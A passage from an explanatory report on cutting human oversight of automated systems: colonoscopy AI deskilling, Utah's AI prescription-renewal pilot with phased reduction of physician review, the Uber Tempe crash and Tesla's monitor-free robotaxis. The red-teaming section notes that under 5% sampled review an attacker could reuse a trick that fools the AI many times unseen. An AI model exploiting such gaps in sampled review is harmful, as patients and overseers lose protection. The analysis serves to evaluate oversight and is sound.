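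*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen and was on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years of experience.

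In the same later period, the rate with AI was 25.3%, which was higher than the rate without AI but no higher than the doctors' rate before they had AI.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter may explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time per patient. The patients may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know why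 more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if their high autumn rates had been due to chance.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. In the later period they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they kept practising unaided. If the AI did cause the drop, a change in habits seems more likely than a loss of ability. Perhaps the doctors had become used to waiting for the marks and searched less carefully when there were none. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call such a shift "skill reallocation" and argue that it can be harmless if doctors put the attention to better use. Replying to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way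 to generate hypotheses.

Later work has been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in performance in colonoscopies without AI, although the researchers included the system's developers.

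The Norwegian result does not necessarily contradict the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the AI had been permanently withdrawn, while the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it. They suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would be good for doctors' long-term skill but would help less in an outage, when they must work without the AI at short notice.

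The Polish findings also suggest a possible bias in MASAI, because the same radiologists read for both groups. If working with the AI had made them less careful without it, the control group would have done worse than normal double reading, and the AI group would have looked too good by comparison. There is little sign of this, since the control group's detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 was about the same as the screening programme's before the trial.

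To protect unaided skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, as Bainbridge recommended manual control in every shift. The Polish centres already had days without AI, and their detection rate still fell, so practice alone may not be enough. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that tracks only the combined rate could miss a decline in the skill it would need during an outage.

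## Utah's prescription pilot: reducing physician review in three phases

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every image. A pilot in Utah is meant to go further by letting an AI system renew most prescriptions before a physician sees them. Doctronic, the company running the pilot, agreed with the state to reduce physician review in three phases. Physicians first check every renewal before it goes out, then every renewal afterwards, and finally only a sample.

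The service went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), and patients pay $4 per renewal. Doctronic needed an exemption because only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lawmakers created in 2024, can grant a temporary exemption if the agency that regulates the activity agrees. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months, though patients can still sue the company.

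Doctronic's case for the pilot, according to Medical Economics (2026), is that renewing a blood pressure medicine takes little judgement if the patient has taken it for two years and nothing has changed. A physician must still approve the renewal, and some patients run out while they wait.

### What happens when a patient asks for a renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes each step. The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the name, drug and dose from the photo. If it cannot read them or match the name, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support.

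Next, the system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it must pass the case to a physician.

The AI then interviews the patient. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new symptoms or changes in health. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

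A case must go to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is medically complex, contains conflicting information or raises a safety concern. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it to a Doctronic physician if they have doubts.

Most of these triggers depend on what the patient tells the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record could add, including recent blood tests, blood pressure readings and notes from hospital stays. A patient who takes metformin for diabetes may have failing kidneys but feel well, so truthful answers might not reveal the problem. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," four researchers wrote in a medical journal article quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

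### The phases in the signed agreement

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share the AI approves, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

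In phase 3, physicians also analyse the escalated cases every quarter, and the company reviews the whole system once a year.

The agreement names these measures but gives no number that the AI must reach, so the office decides whether the pilot moves on. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Fixing the number in advance, as the Swedish researchers did with their margin, makes it harder to decide later that a disappointing result is good enough.

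A physician reads every renewal in phases 1 and 2, but in phase 1 the physician can refuse a bad renewal before the prescription goes out. In phase 2 the physician reads it afterwards, when the patient may already have collected the medicine. The physician then has to cancel the prescription or reach the patient before the drug does harm. A blood thinner might do harm within a few days if the patient has started to bleed, while a needless vitamin D supplement (also on the list) could be harmless for months. The agreement sets no deadline for the later review.

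### Which 250?

Published accounts differ on when phase 1 ends. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts the first 250 patients overall, while Nonalgorithmic counts 250 requests in each medication group. The signed agreement also counts 250 patients in total, but the rule has since changed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within it. The office must still approve the move.

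The new rule is much safer. The original list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug. If one patient in 50 asked for a blood thinner, the first 250 would include about five such patients, and five correct decisions in a row are compatible with a true error rate as high as 45%. Blood thinners could still have left phase 1 with all the other drugs on that evidence.

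The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes of medicine, such as cardiovascular drugs and blood thinners. If the state uses those classes as its groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance, nine times as many as before.

### What a clean record would prove

By the rule of three, if reviewers found no dangerous renewals in phase 1, the true rate could still be up to 1.2%. If they found none in phase 2, it could be up to 0.3%. If the AI then renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year, up to 30 of them could be dangerous.

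The two phases together give 1,250 cases and a limit of 0.24%. But Doctronic plans to update its guidelines and safety settings regularly and to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the phase 3 version may differ from the one the physicians checked.

The physicians also see the AI's decision before making their own, and they presumably work from the same interview and pharmacy records, so they would miss the failing kidneys too. A high agreement rate shows that the AI decides much as a physician would on limited information, but it is weaker evidence that the renewals are safe.

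### How many bad renewals a sample lets through

In phase 3, physicians review only a fraction of the renewals. If they pick a share s at random and recognise every bad renewal they review, the chance that they catch at least one of k bad renewals is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

With a 5% sample, each bad renewal has a 95% chance of going unreviewed. The chance that physicians have reviewed none of them is 51% after 13 bad renewals (0.95¹³) and 49% after 14, so it takes 14 before physicians are more likely than not to have seen one. With a 10% sample, it takes seven.

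| Share reviewed | Bad renewals before the chance of having seen one passes 50% | Before it passes 95% | Before it passes 50%, if reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 28 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 14 |

How long it takes to catch a bad renewal depends on the volume. Even if phase 2 found no errors, it could not rule out an error rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 renewals a month would include three bad ones. A 5% sample would need nearly five months to have a 50% chance of catching one, and a 10% sample would need a little over two. Because the reviews are monthly, a physician may not see the case until weeks after the patient started taking the pills.

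A sample is better at detecting common errors. If physicians would reject 9% of the AI's renewals, reviewing 50 would turn up four or five of these. The physicians could then conclude that the system was faulty, but they would still have to search the remaining 950 renewals for other affected patients. Doctronic has promised to log every decision, which would make that search possible.

Besides the sampled physician review, a second AI is supposed to review every conversation, pharmacists can object, and patients can complain. But if a blood test is missing from the conversation, the second AI won't see it either, and many patients would not know that anything was wrong. Physicians could improve their odds of catching a harmful error, without doing more work, by checking every blood thinner prescription and fewer allergy pill prescriptions instead of the same share of each.

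### The published results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommendation to renew in six or seven of every 100 cases.

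In phase 1, the physician's view prevailed. In phase 2, those six or seven prescriptions would have gone out before a physician reviewed them. In phase 3, physicians would have reviewed only a 5% sample, so they would never have seen most of them. The 91% agreement rate is also well below the 98% that Legion needs, though agreement may be easier with Legion's narrower list of drugs.

Many of the disagreements were probably minor. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. None of the disagreements Doctronic reported ranked above "minor-to-moderate" on a published risk scale, but the company assigned the ratings and its own physicians did the reviews.

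Journalists later obtained figures for January to September. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of their report, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests, or about a quarter. This is far below the 72% in the earlier results, so the two figures probably count different things. Some requests may have ended before the AI could recommend anything, for example if the identity check failed. But if physicians took over most of the requests it didn't complete, the AI has saved them less work than the 72% suggests.

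In 13 of the reviewed renewals, there were safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. These were 0.6% of all requests, but more than 2% of those the AI completed. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with physicians, which would still fall below Legion's threshold. It has also claimed no adverse events, but that covers only harm the company hears about, and a patient who falls ill may see another doctor who has no reason to contact Doctronic.

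Ten volunteer clinicians have begun checking Doctronic's figures for the state. That is better than relying on the company's staff, but the pilot still has no comparison group, so the state cannot tell whether the AI makes more mistakes with renewals than physicians do.

### The outside security test

An outside team also tried to make the system misbehave (red teaming) and found potential weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly reduce the chance of harm to typical users, and that fixed limits keep the AI from prescribing controlled substances.

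That gives some reassurance about accidents, but attackers don't behave like typical users. The ban on controlled substances removes much of the motive for an attack. In phase 1, someone who fools the AI must also fool a physician before getting the drug, but in the later phases they only have to fool the AI. If 5% of prescriptions are sampled for review, an attacker could use a successful trick a dozen times and, more likely than not, none of those prescriptions would be in the sample.

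### The medical board's demand

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on the regulation of physicians, learned of the pilot only after it had started. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told reporters that the message to the board was "no, you don’t have a say in it", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. A panel of five AI specialists oversaw the programme, none of them a doctor, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

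On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, which a physician uses to adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without these checks, they warned, patients who keep renewing may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

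The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the office and the licensing division replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal in phase 1. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time, and they invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

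The state's response addresses the board's demand for an immediate halt, but not its objection to the plan. The board doubted that an AI should renew prescriptions alone. The state pointed to the physicians involved, but the plan removes them. Once a group of drugs leaves phase 1, the state will need a different argument.

In its memorandum of 6 May, which considered whether to require access to health records, the office pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little attention. Physicians covering for colleagues work through queues of requests without studying each patient's recent tests, and telehealth companies renew medicines for people they have never met. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. Without an AI renewal, some of them may get no medicine at all, and research links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

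The office conceded that a patient's past records matter most in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and that it record why any decline. One reason was again that physicians review everything in phase 1. Another was that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory values on file, and that those on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

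Those proposals would restore some human contact for the riskier drugs. Patients on the blood thinners would see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year, and a physician would handle the request if there were any sign of bleeding. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and has since done so.

### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

Perrone reported in July 2026 that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, though Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Most of the pilot appears to have stayed in phase 1. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by the end of September, so at most two medication groups could have reached 250 renewals, and those groups still needed the office's approval to advance.

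Doctronic's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and extending it required a new decision by the state. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running under an agreement, so the state has probably extended it. Phases 2 and 3 are still largely plans, and there is no evidence yet on how well the later reviews catch errors.

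The state has since approved more pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The companies are August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, respectively. Two hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports.

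Nolla's AI may diagnose patients and start treatment, which Doctronic's may not, so the office's published rules for such pilots are more detailed. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must never have missed a condition that should have stopped it. In the second stage, physicians review its decisions weekly, and in the last they check at least 10% each month.

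Nolla's 95% requirement is looser than Legion's 98%, even though making a diagnosis is harder than renewing a prescription. The limits on treatment partly make up for this. Nolla's AI can prescribe only creams and other medicines for the skin, and only to adults who don't have severe acne and aren't pregnant or breastfeeding, so most of its errors should do little harm.

State officials are also drafting a law on clinical AI. Under their 24 November draft, a review is "meaningful" only if a clinician judges the specific output before it reaches the patient and can reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards does not count. By that standard, Doctronic's second and third phases involve no meaningful review. The draft would allow these phases only under a temporary agreement with the state.

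Under the rules for the newer diagnostic pilots, a company must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then review every case again. That would multiply the number of reviews by ten for a company that had been checking 10% of its cases, and by twenty for one that had been checking 5%. Doctronic could perhaps find enough reviewers among the more than 100 physicians it has seeing patients by video in Utah, but they have other work. If it could not, the state could stop the AI without most patients running out of medicine at once, provided that pharmacists could handle the extra requests. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without a prescriber's approval, usually for up to 30 days.

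## Uber in Tempe, 2018: from two safety operators to one

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself while its safety operator, who was there to watch it and intervene, looked at her phone. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A safety operator may have only a few seconds to act, whereas a physician in Utah who finds a bad prescription renewal afterwards may still have days to reach the patient.

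The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the car, the operator and the company in detail.

### What the two operators did

Originally, one operator sat in the driver's seat, watching the road and ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted when the car or the traffic did something unusual.

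Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after fitting the cars with a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. The company told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision. It let Uber put more test cars on the road, and the tablet let one person do both jobs.

The remaining operator had to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only entries that took one or two touches, but she still had to look away from the road to make them.

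The operator in the Tempe crash started her training as an event tagger and switched to the combined job on 25 October 2017. By the night of the crash, she had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the car driving itself.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
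| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Laser scanner classifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
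| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, directly ahead; too late to steer around it; one-second delay begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Delay ends; alarm sounds; plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
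| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Off | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators often saw them do so.

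Uber had added the one-second delay because the system sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard for them would have been unnecessary. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began.

Limits on braking added to the problem caused by the delay. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It had also capped the rate at which braking could build at 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the system detected the emergency. If the permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the system was designed not to brake hard just to soften the impact. It sounded the alarm, started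 to slow gently and left any further action to the operator.

### The safeguards that were missing

The car was a Volvo XC90, which came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber and Volvo had arranged for both to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

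Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, tested a real car with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and it also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

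Uber's checks on its operators were weak too. The company banned phones and filmed the operator in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually did so because someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

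Uber probably also weakened its camera checks when it removed the event tagger. It encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and those reports led supervisors to look at the videos. Once operators worked alone, they no longer had a colleague in the next seat, who was best placed to see them using a phone and report it.

Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval before testing with an operator on board. The state set up an oversight committee in 2015, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

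### The official cause

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the fading of operators' watchfulness. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

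The NTSB addressed the decision to remove the second operator in its report's findings but not in its statement of cause. It concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do, removed a layer of protection and made the poor oversight more harmful.

### Why people stop watching

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards it 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she was using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

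The NTSB described the operator's phone use as both a deliberate distraction and a typical effect of automation complacency. It could be seen as misconduct, since she knew the rule against phones, and complacency could still have contributed. Few people would watch television while steering a car themselves, but the risk can seem small after 73 uneventful loops.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of this effect. Forty people used a computer flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes,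 the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the system's failures.

When the participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This result supports Uber's original division of labour, in which the person in the driver's seat only had to watch. It doesn't prove that people can watch indefinitely, because the sessions lasted only half an hour. Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display effectively for about that long, but Uber's operators could drive for up to four and a half hours before a mandatory break.

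The operator wasn't using the tablet in the final minutes, so its extra work can't have distracted her then. She was doing something much more absorbing that she had chosen herself. With two operators in the car, she would have had to do it in front of a colleague.

A related problem is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Skitka measured one form of it in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier. Eighty students, some with an automated aid and some without, responded to 100 events on a simulated flight display. The aid announced 94 of the events and missed six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it overlooked 0.2.

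The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 events against 84 for those without it. But they were about 13 times as likely to miss the events the aid failed to announce, which are the ones that human backup is there to catch. An organisation that looked only at the total would rightly conclude that the aid helped, and could easily overlook the increase in these misses.

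In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### How long it takes to resume control

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to recognise the hazard and start responding. The car was on a bend when its radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers on a bend don't usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet from her. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time.

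That deadline is probably too early. A full stop took 2.1 seconds, and the calculation seems to subtract all of that from the time available, as if the car kept its speed while braking. In the braking tests, the car needed only about 70 feet to stop, and before the crash it covered its last 70 feet in roughly 1.2 seconds. An operator who braked a little over a second before impact might just have stopped in time, or at least hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

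The car's records also show how quickly this operator reacted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was about to hand over control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. This handover was routine and involved no danger. In the crash, she began to steer about one second after she looked up and braked about 0.7 seconds after that.

Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human to respond. Volvo's warning, at 2.5 seconds, would have given the operator time to brake before impact if she had reacted as fast as she did in the crash. If an alarm had sounded when the radar first detected an object, 5.6 seconds before impact, she would have taken over with 2.6 seconds left, even if she had needed the routine three seconds. But an alarm that sounded for every object the system could not identify would have gone off constantly, and operators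 would have learned to ignore it.

Uber had let the time to recover before serious harm shrink to a few seconds, and it relied on a person to notice the danger without help. A supervisor who watched the video the day after the crash could not have made up for that, but one who had watched video of earlier drives the week before might have.

### Would a second operator have prevented the death?

The NTSB wrote that a second operator could detect a hazard, act on it, and remind the first operator of her duties. It did not conclude that a second operator would have prevented this crash.

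An event tagger might have seen Herzberg, but the tagger's main job was to take notes on a laptop, and during that time nobody might have been watching the road. A tagger who saw her would presumably have had to warn the operator. If the tagger had spotted Herzberg as soon as the car reached the straight, the warning might have taken one second to shout. If the operator then took 1.7 seconds to look up, understand and brake, as she did that night, she would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car might just have stopped in time. If she had braked half a second later, the car would probably have hit Herzberg, though more slowly.

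The tagger could more plausibly have helped by making it awkward to watch television for 40 minutes. Uber treated phone use while operating a car as grounds for dismissal, so the operator would have risked her job by doing it in front of a witness. A tagger would probably have helped in this way, but it isn't certain. Uber was still testing with two people for about half of the period covered by the 18 phone violations, so some may have happened with a colleague in the car.

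Uber's crash record provides far too little evidence to estimate how much removing the second operator raised the risk. One person died in the five months of testing with single operators. The company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car.

### Are two monitors better than one?

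Skitka's research group tested this directly with 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs, all using the same kind of simulated flight display as in the earlier experiment. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times.

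On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the automation did not announce and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, even though they knew their other instruments were always right. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals on either measure. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), states that teams and individuals were equally likely to miss the unannounced events.

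This is strong evidence against the simplest argument for a second person. If each person misses 31% of unannounced events (1.85 out of 6) and the two watch independently, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so pairs would miss about 0.6 events instead of 1.85. A difference that large would very probably have shown up in an experiment with 48 pairs and 48 individuals.

It could have missed a smaller one. Judging from how widely the scores varied, even if a second person had prevented a third of these errors, the result would more likely than not have not been statistically significant.

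People in a group may also put in less effort because they expect others to do the work. Skitka cites an experiment in which people spotting brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center found that professional pilots also make such errors in two-person crews. But the study included no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

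Like the event tagger in Uber's old arrangement, the co-pilot in the experiment with students had other work to do. But no student was breaking a rule that a partner might enforce. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a busy tagger would have spotted Herzberg, and it doesn't show whether the tagger would have kept the operator off her phone.

Students who learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the aid's wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they overlooked just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must check the aid's instructions made no significant difference. In the Tempe crash, the operator failed to notice something the automation had not announced, which is the kind of error the training did not reduce.

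### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It limited the cars to 25 mph, down from 45 mph in Tempe. At 25 mph, a car can stop in about a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so the lower limit gave operators more time, and it also made a collision less deadly.

Each car again had two people. The one in the driver's seat now only had to watch the road and take over if necessary. The other entered the notes and was explicitly required to watch the road too. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

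Uber also changed the car. It moved its own radar to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on. It removed the one-second delay, allowed the car to brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash, and let the braking force build four times as fast. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

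Uber fixed the radar conflict within nine months of the crash, so it could probably have fixed it before sending out cars with one operator. It also set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

The NTSB judged that the second operator and the live camera checks together began to address the failures of oversight. Uber introduced them at the same time as the lower speed and the new software, so no one could tell from its later record how much the second operator contributed. The camera may have been more reliable than the second operator in guarding against phone use, since a person can get bored or hesitate to report a colleague.

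The Tempe crash strongly influenced the testing guidance that Pennsylvania published in July 2018. To test above 25 mph, a company must either have two people in the front seats or give a single operator enhanced training. Compliance is voluntary, but by November 2019 all six companies testing in the state had obtained permits and were using two operators. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its rules for cars with an operator on board, so other companies could still test there with one person and no plan for keeping that person attentive.

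## Tesla in Austin, 2025–2026: removing the safety monitor

Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor, its term for a safety operator, in the front seat of every car. Seven months later it began carrying passengers with no monitor in the car, whereas Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. By then Tesla had reported 14 crashes, all with a monitor on board, so its record could not show how safe the cars would be without one.

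### From one monitor to none

The service started with about a dozen Model Y cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced tests of cars with nobody inside. The first passengers rode without a monitor on 22 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI said "a few" cars would run this way. EV Powered counted 41 cars in the Austin fleet at about that time.

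Most later counts come from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the service. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) and DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi全面取消车内安全员* both cite it. On 3 September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, mentions a "small number" of Cybercabs in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), while San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reports "dozens".

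| Date | Cars in Austin without a monitor | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | None of about 12 | Bloomberg Law |
| 22 January 2026 | "A few" | Tesla's head of AI |
| June 2026 | At most about 16, the number of active cars | Robotaxi Tracker, cited by Electrek |
| Mid-August 2026 | 54, and about 30 in other cities | Robotaxi Tracker, cited by DoNews |
| 3 September 2026 | An unknown number of Model Ys, plus a "small number" or "dozens" of Cybercabs | NHTSA and San Angelo LIVE! |

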